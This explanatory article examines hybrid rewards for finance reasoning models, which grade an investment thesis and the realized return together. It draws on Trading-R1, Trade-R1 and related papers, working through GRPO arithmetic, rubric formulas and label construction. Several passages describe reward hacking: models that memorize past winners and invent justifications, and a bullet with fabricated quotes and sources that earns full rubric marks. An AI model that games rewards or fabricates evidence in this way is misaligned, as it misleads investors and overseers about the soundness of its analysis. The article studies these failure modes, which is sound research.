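# Hybrid rewards in finance reasoning models: grading the investment thesis and the realized return together

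## Why grade both the reasoning and the result

A finance reasoning model is a large language model that reads documents about a company or a market, writes an investment thesis and ends with a trading decision. The thesis is a case for buying, holding or selling an asset, with claims, evidence, risks and a recommendation. Developers train some of these models by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each answer a score, called the reward, and updates to the model make high-scoring answers more likely. A hybrid reward combines a score for the thesis with a score for what the price did after the decision.

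In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make trading decisions. Each prompt covers one company on one day and includes recent prices, technical indicators, financial statements, news, insider dealings, analyst ratings and some macroeconomic series. The paper gives a rough prompt length of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is a little high, since its own counts average between 15,000 and 23,000 for ten of the fourteen securities. The model writes a thesis of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and ends with one of five ratings, from strong sell to strong buy. Suppose it chooses "buy" for one of these prompts.

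One way to score that answer is by the realized return, the price change that followed over a fixed holding period. If the stock rises from 100 to 104 in ten days while the market index gains 1%, the realized return is 4% and the excess return over the index is 3%. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards its model with this ten-day excess return over the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, minus 0.15% in costs for each side of the trade. Xiao and colleagues divide returns by volatility, the standard deviation of recent returns, and convert the result into a target rating. These returns are available immediately during training because the prompts come from past dates and the later prices are already known.

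The other way is to score the thesis against a list of criteria, called a thesis rubric. Trading-R1 applies fixed text checks for layout and citations, while Trade-R1 uses a judge model, a second language model that scores the thesis against stated criteria. Much of this scoring concerns grounding, which is whether the documents in the prompt support the claims in the thesis.

### Four ways a trade can turn out

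A thesis can be sound or unsound, and the trade can gain or lose. In the table, a gain means the price moved in the decision's favor.

| Thesis | Outcome | Reward from the return alone | Reward from the rubric alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Gain | High, rightly | High, rightly |
| Sound | Loss | Low; wrong if the loss was bad luck | High; wrong if the loss had a cause that the rubric leaves out |
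| Unsound | Gain | High, wrongly | Low, rightly |
| Unsound | Loss | Low, rightly | Low, rightly |

Return-only training, in which the market result is the whole reward, can reward bad reasoning and punish good reasoning because returns depend partly on luck. Sun and colleagues write the observed return as r = r* + ξ, where r* is the part that the reasoning justifies and ξ is random noise. The noise is large. If, for illustration, soundly argued purchases beat the index 55% of the time and badly argued ones 50% of the time, return-only training punishes 45% of sound theses and rewards 50% of unsound ones. The model can learn to prefer sound theses only from the five-point difference in how often the two kinds are rewarded.

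More data would help, but market data accumulate slowly. Trading-R1's corpus has about 100,000 training samples, but they cover fewer than 5,000 separate pairs of security and day. Xiao and colleagues used 14 securities over 354 trading days and assembled about 20 different prompts for each pair. The pairs' holding periods overlap, so there are even fewer independent outcomes.

A model can also earn the return without doing the analysis, since in a rising market it only has to remember which stocks rose. Sun and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning turns models into "momentum machines" that memorize past winners and invent the justification. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Janus-Q* that training on profit alone often produces strategies that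 exploit short-term noise. Both papers present these claims as motivation and rely on earlier work to support them, but Sun and colleagues also test theirs by training a return-only model, Market-Only, alongside their hybrid models.

Rubric-only training fails on a different case, a sound thesis that loses money for a reason rather than by chance. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge what they call a thesis-to-decision gap, in which a company with strong fundamentals may still be a poor short-term trade and an overvalued one may keep rising. For example, a thesis can make an accurate, well-sourced case for an excellent company and still lose money because the price already reflects everything in it. A rubric-only reward gives that thesis full marks each time. It also gives the model no reason to prefer a well-argued "buy" to a well-argued "sell" on the same stock. And because a rubric can only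 score signs of soundness, the model may learn to produce those signs without reasoning soundly.

Grading both the thesis and the return is not necessarily better than grading one. No combination of the two scores can tell whether a particular gain was luck. A hybrid reward can shift the average result, but whether that shift is worth having depends on what the thesis score is for. Sun and colleagues want it to filter noisy returns, which works only if theses that score well also lead to decisions that keep making money. Xiao and colleagues care more about the thesis itself. They say they deliberately put readability and structured argument ahead of marginal gains in performance, because investors need a rationale they can check. That aim would still hold even if thesis scores did not predict returns.

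Evidence from outside finance also suggests that grading the reasoning can backfire. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of learned graders (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes outcome rewards, which score a complete response, from process rewards, which score each step. Process rewards often help in choosing among finished answers, but their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better and noisy step scores may lead to severe reward hacking. The finding does not carry over directly to investment theses, which usually receive one score for the whole text. Still, the case for grading a thesis depends on market returns being a much worse training signal than the checks available in mathematics and programming, where a checker can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests.

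The finance papers agree on that point, though they put it differently. Sun and colleagues describe market rewards as verifiable but random. According to *SHARP* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), trading lacks the kind of verifiable signals available in mathematics. Anyone can look up the price, but it does not show whether the argument was right.

### How the two scores reach the model

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with example answers and adjust the model so that it assigns a higher probability to each successive token of the example. In Trading-R1, the examples are theses that other language models helped to write, each supporting a decision that agrees with what the market later did. This procedure teaches the model to imitate the examples, but it never compares two of the model's own answers to see which is better. Xiao and colleagues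 report that a model trained this way often overfits to superficial patterns.

Reinforcement learning makes that comparison. Trading-R1 and Trade-R1 both use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Xiao and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues on mathematical reasoning. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (eight in Trade-R1), scores each, and computes an advantage for answer i:

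Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the rewards in the group. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model answers one prompt four times, with three theses for buying a stock and one for selling it, and the stock then rises. In this invented example, the return reward is 1 for a correct direction and −1 for a wrong one, and a rubric scores each thesis from 0 to 1. The hybrid reward is the sum of the two, the simplest way to combine them.

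| Answer | Return reward | Advantage, return only | Thesis score | Sum | Advantage, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, well argued | 1 | 0.58 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Buy, passably argued | 1 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| Buy, badly argued | 1 | 0.58 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.00 |
| Sell, well argued | −1 | −1.73 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.62 |

With the return alone, the group mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so training reinforces all three purchases equally, including the badly argued one. With the sum, the mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.80. The badly argued purchase now scores exactly the mean, so training does not reinforce it. The well-argued sale still scores lowest, and if the rise was a fluke, penalizing the sale is a mistake that the thesis score barely reduces.

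If all four answers say "buy" and earn the same return reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt under return-only GRPO, because every reward equals the mean. Under the hybrid reward, the thesis scores alone then determine the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same spread however close together the scores are. Scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, namely −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Trivial differences in the judge model's scores can therefore affect training as much as real differences in quality.

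The update itself works token by token. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. GRPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

over the tokens of all the answers, where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Once a token in a good answer has become more likely by the fraction ε, pushing it further earns nothing, and this keeps each step small. A second term penalizes drift away from a reference model, which in Trading-R1 is the supervised one.

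A is the same for every token of an answer. A 7,000-token thesis with one fatal error in its valuation paragraph gets a single number, and the update makes the sound paragraphs less likely along with the bad one. Chen and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. A loss is a single figure that doesn't show which step failed, and adding a single thesis score to the return does not solve this. Comparing answers within a group removes whatever affects them all alike, such as a rise in the whole market, but not the luck of the particular stock. Sun and colleagues count the removal of these shared effects as a reason to use GRPO.

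Researchers test whether any of this produced a better trader by running a backtest, a simulation of the trading strategy on past data. They often summarize the resulting returns with two figures, the Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Xiao and colleagues set the risk-free rate at 4% a year and annualize a daily ratio by multiplying it by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. A strategy that earns 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.05 and an annual ratio of about 0.8. Maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from an earlier peak. A portfolio that goes from 100 to 120, down to 102 and up to 115 has a maximum drawdown of 15%, the fall from 120 to 102.

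### From market feedback to hybrid rewards

Researchers used market results to train language models before anyone combined those results with a thesis score in the way described here. In May 2024, Koa and colleagues published SEP, a system for explainable stock prediction with self-reflective language models. Xiao and colleagues describe it as using reinforcement learning with memory and reflection to refine predictions based on market history. Fin-R1 (2025) applied reinforcement learning to financial reasoning. Xiao and colleagues cite it among work on financial question answering, a task they consider poorly matched to the sequential decisions of trading. *FinWorld* (2025), an open-source platform, applied GRPO in two stages, first on financial reasoning datasets and then in market environments.

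Trading-R1 followed in September 2025 with rewards for structure, evidence and decision. In January 2026, Trade-R1 made the weight of a market return depend on the judge model's score. Trade-R1 describes Trading-R1 as largely outcome-driven, which is somewhat unfair because two of Trading-R1's three rewards are tied to the text.

At least two more models use both signals, bringing the total for 2025 and 2026 to at least four. *Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, December 2025) trains a model to choose among factors, which are numerical signals for ranking stocks. The reward comes from the resulting portfolio and is lowered when a judge model finds faults such as contradictions or invented content. Janus-Q, from February 2026, is a borderline case because it does not grade the quality of the argument. It rewards trading profit around news events, discounts that profit when the model misidentifies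 the type of event, and checks that the required reasoning sections are present. Of these four, only Trading-R1 and Trade-R1 score a written case for particular stocks against how those stocks then performed. Alpha-R1 and Trade-R1 share six authors, so the four are not fully independent efforts.

*Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026) describes a similar approach, but it may not train a language model. Three judge models score the recorded behavior of a stock-prediction system, and their scores feed a reinforcement learning reward. The judges' failure labels refer to actions of SAC, an algorithm common in numerical control, so the part being trained seems to be a controller.

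SHARP (Chen and colleagues, May 2026) uses profit and loss to revise the written trading rules that a language model follows, without changing the model's weights.

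## What a thesis rubric measures

A thesis rubric can measure form, grounding or quality of judgment. A grader can check form, such as headed sections and citations, from the thesis alone. To check grounding, the grader also needs the documents in the prompt. To check judgment, the grader has to know what a competent analyst would have considered. Some of that may appear in neither the thesis nor the documents, such as whether the share price already reflects a piece of good news.

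A thesis can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a well-organized report can be based on invented figures, or get every figure right and still recommend a bad purchase. The table sorts the four trained models' thesis scores by what each score computes, which is not always what its name suggests.

| Thesis score | What changes the score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trading-R1, structure reward | Number of sections; headers, bullets, bold text and tables | Form |
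| Trading-R1, evidence reward | Bullets that contain an opinion, a quote and a source | Form |
| Janus-Q, section check | Presence of the required reasoning sections | Form |
| Janus-Q, event check | Correct identification of the type of news event | Closest to grounding |
| Alpha-R1, judge's penalty | Contradictions and invented content | Mostly grounding |
| Trade-R1, consistency score | Agreement between evidence, reasoning and decision | Mostly grounding |

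None of these scores covers judgment, although Trade-R1's comes near it in one of its three parts.

### Form: Trading-R1's structure and evidence rewards

Xiao and colleagues give exact formulas for both of their text rewards. The model writes its thesis in sections marked by tags and must include a conclusion. The structure reward starts from S, the number of analysis sections without the conclusion:

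- For 5 to 7 sections, R_count = 1.
- For fewer than 5, R_count = max(0.3, 0.7 × S/5).
- For more than 7, R_count = max(0.3, 1 − 0.15 × (S − 7)).

Four sections therefore earn 0.56 and eight earn 0.85. Each section, including the conclusion, then earns 0.3 for containing a header, 0.4 for bullet points, 0.2 for bold text and 0.1 for a table. The total is

R_structure = 0.6 × R_count + 0.4 × (average section score).

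A thesis scores 1.0 if it has six sections and a conclusion that each contain all four elements and at least 50 words, regardless of content. Oddly, a section under 50 words gets a flat 0.2, while a longer section of plain prose with none of the four elements gets 0. A thesis with six careful but unformatted sections and a conclusion scores 0.60, and cutting every section to 40 words would raise its score to 0.68.

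This reward has a modest aim, which is to teach a small model to sort a long, noisy prompt into categories such as fundamentals, news and analyst ratings. Xiao and colleagues call this relatively straightforward because they had already labeled the parts of the prompt, after finding that the model struggled to tell unlabeled sources apart. They also suggest that a firm with its own annotated theses could label each section, for example marking fundamentals as positive and insider dealings as negative, and train on those labels. That would go beyond form, but their published reward doesn't include it.

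The evidence reward has a more ambitious purpose. Earlier internal versions of the model hallucinated, meaning that they made claims the input did not support. Xiao and colleagues had encouraged longer reasoning, and they found that this could make a small model less faithful to a long prompt. Their remedy is a fixed pattern for each bullet point: an opinion, then a quote in italics, then a source in code formatting. A bullet's score is

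R_bullet = 0.4 × R_opinion + 0.35 × (1 if it has a quote) + 0.25 × (1 if it has a source).

The opinion is the text before the first citation. If the bullet has both a quote and a source, R_opinion is 1 for an opinion of 15 to 90 words. Shorter opinions score proportionally less, and longer ones lose 0.02 for each word above 90, down to a minimum of 0.5. If the quote or the source is missing, R_opinion is at most 0.3.

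Two hypothetical bullets about the same company each contain a 20-word opinion. The first says, "Cloud revenue will keep growing faster than management expects because large customers have already signed multi-year contracts at higher prices." The model follows it with an italic quote and a source in code formatting, both made up. The second says, "Operating margin fell from 31% to 27% over the year because the company spent more on data centers and staff." This is accurate, but it has no quote or source.

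- The bullet with made-up evidence scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1.0.
- The accurate bullet scores 0.4 × 0.3 + 0 + 0 = 0.12.

With a genuine quote and source, the accurate bullet would also score 1.0, so the reward cannot separate it from the fabrication.

The next step makes the accurate bullet more costly still. A section's score is 0.3 times a score for the number of bullets, which is 1 for four to seven, plus 0.7 times the harmonic mean of the bullet scores. The harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and low values dominate it. Suppose a section has three bullets that score 1.0 each. Its bullet count earns 0.75, so the section scores 0.925. Adding the accurate bullet as a fourth lowers the section to 0.55, while adding the fabricated one raises it to 1.0. A second harmonic mean combines the sections, so with five perfect sections alongside it,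 the section with the accurate bullet pulls the whole thesis down to 0.88. (For a section with no bullets at all, the printed formula comes to zero divided by zero.)

No term in the formula compares the quote with the prompt. A simple program could do this by searching the prompt for the quoted words. That would catch invented quotes, but not genuine quotes that fail to support the opinion they accompany. Other parts of the training may help. After the evidence stage, Xiao and colleagues sample theses from the model and keep those with "professional and faithful claims" for further training, but they do not explain how they decide which claims are faithful. The model may also have learned to quote accurately from its supervised examples, if their quotes were accurate. But the evidence reward itself does not encourage accurate quotation, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations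 persist, particularly when small models handle long and noisy inputs. More elaborate form checks would not necessarily have helped, since an earlier version, Trading-R0, had them and failed in training.

### Grounding: Trade-R1's three-way consistency score

Sun and colleagues compare the thesis with its sources. Their prompts approach 30,000 tokens, and they argue that a judge model reading that much text attends too little to the passages that matter. They therefore retrieve the relevant evidence before the judge scores the thesis.

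For each stock the model chose, a program finds every mention in the prompt by exact string matching. It then compares these passages with the model's answer using an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and keeps the closest matches as evidence. This cuts the judge's input to about 10,000 tokens and halves the evaluation time per training step.

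The judge model, Doubao-seed-1.8, then gives three scores:

- **Factuality** compares the evidence with the reasoning. A thesis that misstates the company's revenue should lose points here.
- **Deduction** compares the reasoning with the decision. A thesis that lists five reasons to sell and ends with "buy" should score badly.
- **Consistency** compares the evidence with the decision. It should penalize buying a company whose only news is a profit warning, however smooth the argument.

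The thesis score, s, is the mean of the three and lies between 0 and 1.

A mean cannot ensure that high scores go only to output that is factually grounded, logically deduced and consistent with the evidence, although Sun and colleagues say this design does. Suppose the model invents its reason for a purchase that the evidence supports on other grounds. The judge might give 0.1 for factuality, 1.0 for deduction and 0.9 for consistency, and s would be 0.67. The harmonic mean that Trading-R1 uses for its bullets would give 0.25. It would suit Trade-R1 better, since a thesis with an invented reason should not earn most of the marks by being coherent.

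The retrieval step can also leave out relevant evidence. It includes only passages that name the stock, so it may exclude news of an interest-rate rise or a rival's new product, and sound reasoning about that news may then look unsupported. It also ranks passages by their similarity to the answer, which favors topics the answer already discusses. A warning that the thesis ignores may therefore be left out, although if a stock has only a few mentions, all of them may be included. How strictly the judge treats such cases depends on its instructions, which the paper does not print.

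Even a perfect judge of grounding would miss one common mistake. Sun and colleagues print a case dated August 13, 2025, in which the model reads a briefing on the previous day's market news and recommends five purchases. One is Webtoon Entertainment, an online comics company. According to the briefing, it had earned an adjusted $0.07 a share when analysts expected a loss of $0.15, and its sales were about 2% above forecasts. A brief thesis that reports these figures correctly and concludes "buy" should get high marks on all three scores, because the evidence supports the reasoning, the decision follows from the reasoning, and good results are consistent with a purchase.

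But other investors had the same news. If a stock closed at $10 and the results make it worth $12, it may already trade at $12 by the time the model recommends it. The thesis score is the same either way, because none of the three comparisons involves the price. The paper does not report whether Webtoon or the other four stocks had already moved, so these were not necessarily bad trades. Still, the case shows that a model can recommend a purchase based on public news without having to check the price to earn its thesis score.

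The return-based reward partly makes up for this. If the price fully reflects the news, the purchase should earn an excess return of about zero on average, minus trading costs. But a single return is a noisy signal, and the thesis score doesn't alert the model to a problem that an analyst could have seen beforehand.

The same case is a hard test for the deduction score. The prompt gave the model the role of a turnaround specialist looking for distressed companies with new management and progress in reducing debt. The briefing contained no such information about the five companies. The model's reasoning includes repeated statements that this information is missing, but still treats strong earnings as a possible sign of a turnaround. A strict judge would mark down that inference, which a lenient one might accept. Sun and colleagues do not report the judge's scores for the case.

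### Judgment: valuation, disproof and position size

A thesis can be grounded in its sources and still be wrong. Xiao and colleagues found that one of their data sources wrongly gave the price-earnings ratio (share price divided by earnings per share) of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as 38. A thesis that copies this figure is fully grounded, but an analyst who knows the usual range would question it before building an argument on it.

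An experienced reader of investment theses would also want to know what the asset is worth compared with its price, what would prove the thesis wrong, and how much to invest. Neither Trading-R1 nor Trade-R1 scores any of these. In Trading-R1, a section on valuation gets the same score as any other section with the same formatting, and a bullet about a serious risk gets the same score as one about good news. In Trade-R1, the judge can compare the figures in a valuation with the evidence, but no score measures whether the valuation leaves room for a profit.

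Position size is a special case because the models hardly choose it. Trading-R1's five ratings correspond to portfolio weights, so "strong buy" implies a different position size from "buy", but the model does not have to justify the size. In Trade-R1, Sun and colleagues weight the chosen stocks by market capitalization (the total value of a company's shares), so a rubric could not sensibly grade position sizes unless the model set them.

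Newer finance rubrics go further on some of these points, but the phrase "expert rubric" can overstate the experts' role. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 research questions with 2,464 grading criteria, about six per question. (Yijia Xiao is also the first author of Trading-R1.) The experts mainly checked the rubric after a language model had drafted the questions, a reference thesis for each and the criteria, with input from practitioners. Professional annotators marked which criteria were feasible, which took about 1.2 hours per question, and 411 of the 500 questions they reviewed met the standard.

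A thesis rubric has pre-cutoff criteria, which cover facts a researcher could have found by the date of the question, and post-cutoff criteria, which reward a report for anticipating later events. A judge model scores the report on each criterion from 0 (not addressed) to 4 (fully grounded), and the report's overall score is the share of available points it earns. A report scored 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 on six criteria gets 11 of 24 points, or 46%.

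Post-cutoff criteria come closer to measuring judgment than anything in Trading-R1 or Trade-R1, since a report cannot satisfy them by repeating its sources. They also bring luck back into the thesis score, because a report gets no points for good reasons if the scenario they support fails to occur. Post-cutoff criteria are also much harder to satisfy. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the paper's system earned 45.7% of the pre-cutoff points and 11.8% of the post-cutoff points.

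*FinanceHarness* includes valuation as one of the system's tools and as part of one of the nine topics. The criteria are private to protect the benchmark, so outsiders cannot check how many deal with valuation. The paper's description of the criteria does not mention position size or what would disprove a thesis.

Xiao, Han and colleagues also used rubric scores as a training reward, without any market return. They trained the system with GRPO on 172 separate, machine-made examples. The reward weighted generated criteria at 0.6 and a judge's view of the report's coherence, grounding and underlying research steps at 0.4. The overall benchmark score rose from 32.4% to 32.8%. The untrained system's score has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the gain is little evidence that the training improved the analysis.

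*FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes a way to catch errors like the false price-earnings ratio. Its criteria include an expected value, the correct figure as of a given date. A thesis that faithfully copied 38 would lose points under a criterion that includes the true ratio. One software agent researches each value and another verifies it, and values that fail verification go to a human. The agents follow expert guidance, and a firm can use its own standard. On three finance benchmarks written by experts, the resulting rubrics track expert scoring as closely as those from the strongest alternative generator tested. But expected values work best for questions with a known answer, and there is seldom a known answer to how much a fund should invest.

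*FinResearchBench II* (2026) derives its rubrics without having experts write them. A panel of three language models, which had been compared with three human experts on a sample, screens 14,450 candidate criteria for 104 real financial queries for consistency. Of these, 3,687 pass and 2,600 make the final set. This costs far less than expert annotation, but it may filter out the criteria that matter most here, those that require judgment, because judges probably agree more easily on whether a report states a company's revenue than on whether its valuation is sensible.

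The most explicit published reward for judgment comes from general forecasting. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, train a model to research future events and assign probabilities to them. Their rubric has five dimensions: search, evidence, inference, probability and history (the model's record of its findings). The judge never sees the outcome. It scores, among other things, whether the model considers competing scenarios, has a defensible basis for its probabilities and keeps conflicting evidence in its record. These criteria are the nearest published equivalent to requiring a thesis to include what would prove it wrong. The probability criteria would also help with position size, since the right size depends on how confident the investor should be.

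Each dimension has three criteria scored 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is the average across dimensions on a scale from 0 to 1. A fabricated fact or another critical violation replaces the whole reward with −1. In Trade-R1, by contrast, an invented reason removes at most a third of the thesis score if the other two parts are sound.

The evidence is mixed on whether judgment of this kind improves forecasts. Chai and colleagues examined 150 research attempts on 30 live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. The researchers conclude that one cannot detect bad reasoning from outcomes. An equally fair reading is that avoiding those errors did not make the predictions more accurate in this small sample.

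Their training results are more encouraging. They report Brier scores, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On 229 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, rubric training with Proximal Policy Optimization improved the score from 0.192 to 0.151. On 126 Polymarket questions, it improved the score from 0.162 to 0.147, though the share of correct predictions fell from 77.8% to 77.0%. Training with GRPO improved the scores less, to 0.176 and 0.160. A rubric that ignores outcomes can apparently improve forecast probabilities, but these questions covered general events, and the results don't show that the same would hold for stock returns.

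### How rubrics differ from process reward models

Sun and colleagues call their method "process-level" verification, which makes it easy to confuse with a process reward model. Such a model learns to score individual steps, often from steps that people have marked right or wrong. A thesis rubric is instead a set of criteria that a person can read and edit, and Trade-R1's judge gives each answer a single score, s.

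Sun and colleagues check whether the reasoning fits the evidence and the decision, rather than labeling every step. This is partly because nobody can verify a forecast such as "margins will recover next year" when it is written, whereas a mathematician can check a line of a proof immediately.

A rubric that scores small pieces of text is not necessarily a process reward model. Trading-R1's evidence reward grades every bullet separately, but it combines the grades into one number before GRPO uses them, so the credit assignment problem remains.

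Chai and colleagues' method falls between the two approaches. Their model divides its research into segments, each of which ends when the model summarizes its findings or gives its final forecast. The judge applies the rubric to each segment, and the resulting reward trains only that segment's text. Trading-R1's tagged sections would be natural units for grading an investment thesis in the same way, but they depend on one another. If the section on fundamentals overstates revenue, a valuation built on that figure will be wrong even if its own reasoning is sound, and the judge would have to decide which section should lose points.

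## Turning a market return into a training label

The other part of a hybrid reward comes from the market. To turn a return into a score, developers have to choose a holding period and decide what to compare the return with. A 4% rise may be routine for one stock and exceptional for another, and some of it may reflect a rise in the whole market. Trading-R1 converts returns into five target ratings and looks up the reward in a table, while Trade-R1 uses the return itself.

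### Trading-R1's five labels

Trading-R1 compares the model's rating with a volatility-adjusted label, which is meant to be the best rating for that day. Xiao and colleagues prefer ratings to price forecasts because exact price movements are noisy and especially hard for language models to predict. Their Algorithm S1 handles one security at a time:

1. Smooth the daily prices with an exponential moving average, in which each day counts half as much as the day after it. The latest price gets about half of the total weight.
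2. Compute the return on the smoothed price over 3, 7 and 15 days.
3. Divide each return by its volatility, the standard deviation of the last 20 values of the same return. A 7-day return is thus measured against other recent 7-day returns.
4. Add the three results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to get one signal per day.
5. Rank all of the security's signals and cut the ranking at the 3rd, 15th, 53rd and 85th percentiles.

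The weighted average of the three periods is 7.4 days, which fits the holding period of about a week that Xiao and colleagues aim for. They call the weights "empirically-determined" but do not describe the tests behind them. The cut-offs fix how often each label occurs:

| Label | Position in the ranking | Share of days |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Top 15% | 15% |
| Buy | 53rd to 85th percentile | 32% |
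| Hold | 15th to 53rd percentile | 38% |
| Sell | 3rd to 15th percentile | 12% |
| Strong sell | Bottom 3% | 3% |

In an invented example, a calm stock and one four times as volatile both gain 4% over each of the three periods. For both stocks, "buy" starts at a signal of 0.5 and "strong buy" at 1.5.

| | Volatility of 3-, 7- and 15-day returns | Adjusted returns | Signal | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
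| Calm stock | 1.5%, 2.5%, 4% | 2.67, 1.60, 1.00 | 1.80 | Strong buy |
| Volatile stock | 6%, 10%, 16% | 0.67, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.45 | Hold |

The ranking alone would have produced much the same difference without the division by volatility. The algorithm ranks each stock only against itself, and multiplying all of a stock's returns by four does not change their order. A 4% gain is ordinary for the volatile stock and would land near the middle of its ranking with or without the division. The division matters more when a single stock's volatility changes over time, because the same 4% gain then produces a stronger signal in a quiet period than in a turbulent one.

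Adjusting for volatility also hides the size of sudden moves. If a stock has been flat for weeks and then jumps, the jump also raises the volatility used to adjust the return. On the first day that a return includes the jump, the adjusted return is √20, or about 4.5, whether the stock moved 2% or 20%.

Because a stock is ranked against itself, "buy" does not have to mean a gain. A stock that fell for most of the period would still get "buy" or "strong buy" on 47% of days. A stock whose signal was positive on 90% of days would still get "sell" or "strong sell" on 15%, including some days when the signal was positive. This is awkward because Trading-R1 treats "sell" as an instruction to bet against the stock.

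Xiao and colleagues defend the tilt toward buying by citing the long-term rise of large American companies and analysts' own habits. They also acknowledge that their choice of stocks and the rising market of 2024 and 2025 give the model a structural bias toward buying. The label proportions are partly a matter of preference, and they suggest that a fund could change them to own more technology stocks or trade less often.

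### Forward returns in the text, past returns in the formula

A label based on a realized return has to use prices from after the decision. Xiao and colleagues write in two places that the algorithm calculates forward returns, but the formula they print is

R_τ = (EMA − EMA.shift(τ)) / EMA.shift(τ),

where EMA is the smoothed price and τ is 3, 7 or 15 days. The notation is that of pandas, a Python library for data tables, in which shift(τ) with a positive τ retrieves the value from τ rows earlier. The formula therefore compares today's price with an older one.

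The two readings can give opposite labels. Suppose a stock's smoothed price was 100 seven days ago, is 104 today and will be 98 seven days from now. The printed formula gives a 7-day return of 4%, which favors "buy", while the forward return is −5.8%, which favors "sell".

If Xiao and colleagues trained the model on the printed formula, much of the label was already visible in the prompt. The price data in a prompt cover the last 15 days, which is enough to estimate the 3-day and 7-day returns that carry 80% of the weight. The technical indicators add measures of recent momentum and volatility. (Some prompts may lack these data, since Xiao and colleagues vary the sources in each one.) The model could then earn a high reward for its decisions by describing the recent past rather than forecasting.

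The supervised examples would have the same fault, because each example thesis supports a decision that matches the label. The model would first imitate arguments for following the recent trend and then earn rewards for following it. Trading-R1 would also not have a hybrid reward as defined here, because none of its reward would depend on what the market did after the decision.

An error in the write-up is perhaps more likely than an error in the training. Shifting the finished return series back by τ days would turn it into forward returns, and the printed algorithm may leave out that line. The appendix also describes a strict separation between the information before a decision and the prices after it. But Xiao and colleagues list capturing "short-term momentum" as an advantage of their labels, which sounds more like a description of past prices.

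Nothing Xiao and colleagues have released settles the question. The web version of their paper has the same formula. On its GitHub page in May 2026, Tauric Research, the group behind the model, described the Trading-R1 repository only as "Terminal coming soon". In August 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still linked to no dataset. Good backtest results would not settle the question either, because buying recent winners can be profitable while trends last.

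Even with forward returns, the smoothing would let past price changes affect the label. Suppose a stock trades at 100 for weeks, jumps to 110 today and stays there. An investor who buys at today's close earns nothing. But today's smoothed price is only 105, and three days later it is 109.4, so the smoothed forward return is 4.2% over three days and 4.7% over seven. The label leans toward "buy" because of a gain that has already happened, and the prompt may well include the news that caused it. Using the unsmoothed closing price as the starting point would remove this problem.

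### The decision matrix

Once a day has a label, a table of 25 numbers gives the reward for each possible rating. Xiao and colleagues state that the rows are the model's predictions and the columns are the labels:

| Model's rating | Label: strong sell | Label: sell | Label: hold | Label: buy | Label: strong buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sell | 1.00 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −2.00 | −2.25 |
| Sell | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −2.00 |
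| Hold | −1.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Buy | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Strong buy | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

An answer without a readable decision gets −1.5. How this reward combines with the scores for structure and evidence is a separate matter.

Xiao and colleagues want to penalize false optimism about 12% more than false pessimism, arguing that markets fall faster than they rise and that professional investors put protecting capital first. But their printed table penalizes false pessimism more. A "strong buy" on a strong-sell day gets a penalty of 2.00, while a "strong sell" on a strong-buy day gets 2.25. Averaged over the four possible mistakes in each direction, the penalty for false pessimism is 1.94, about 19% higher than the 1.63 for false optimism.

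Swapping the table's rows and columns would fix this but create another mismatch. The text gives the penalties for a wrong "hold" as 1.50 and 1.00, which matches the table as printed, but a swap would change them to 1.25 and 0.75. Without the code, there is no way to tell which version Xiao and colleagues used.

The choice affects what a model learns when it has no useful information. Suppose it gives the same rating every day and the labels occur in their target proportions. Its average reward for always answering "buy" is

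0.03 × (−1.75) + 0.12 × (−1.25) + 0.38 × (−0.75) + 0.32 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.75 = −0.055.

The same calculation for the other ratings gives:

| Rating given every day | Average reward, table as printed | Average reward, rows and columns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sell | −1.33 | −1.31 |
| Sell | −0.92 | −0.86 |
| Hold | −0.33 | −0.175 |
| Buy | −0.055 | −0.188 |
| Strong buy | −0.325 | −0.49 |

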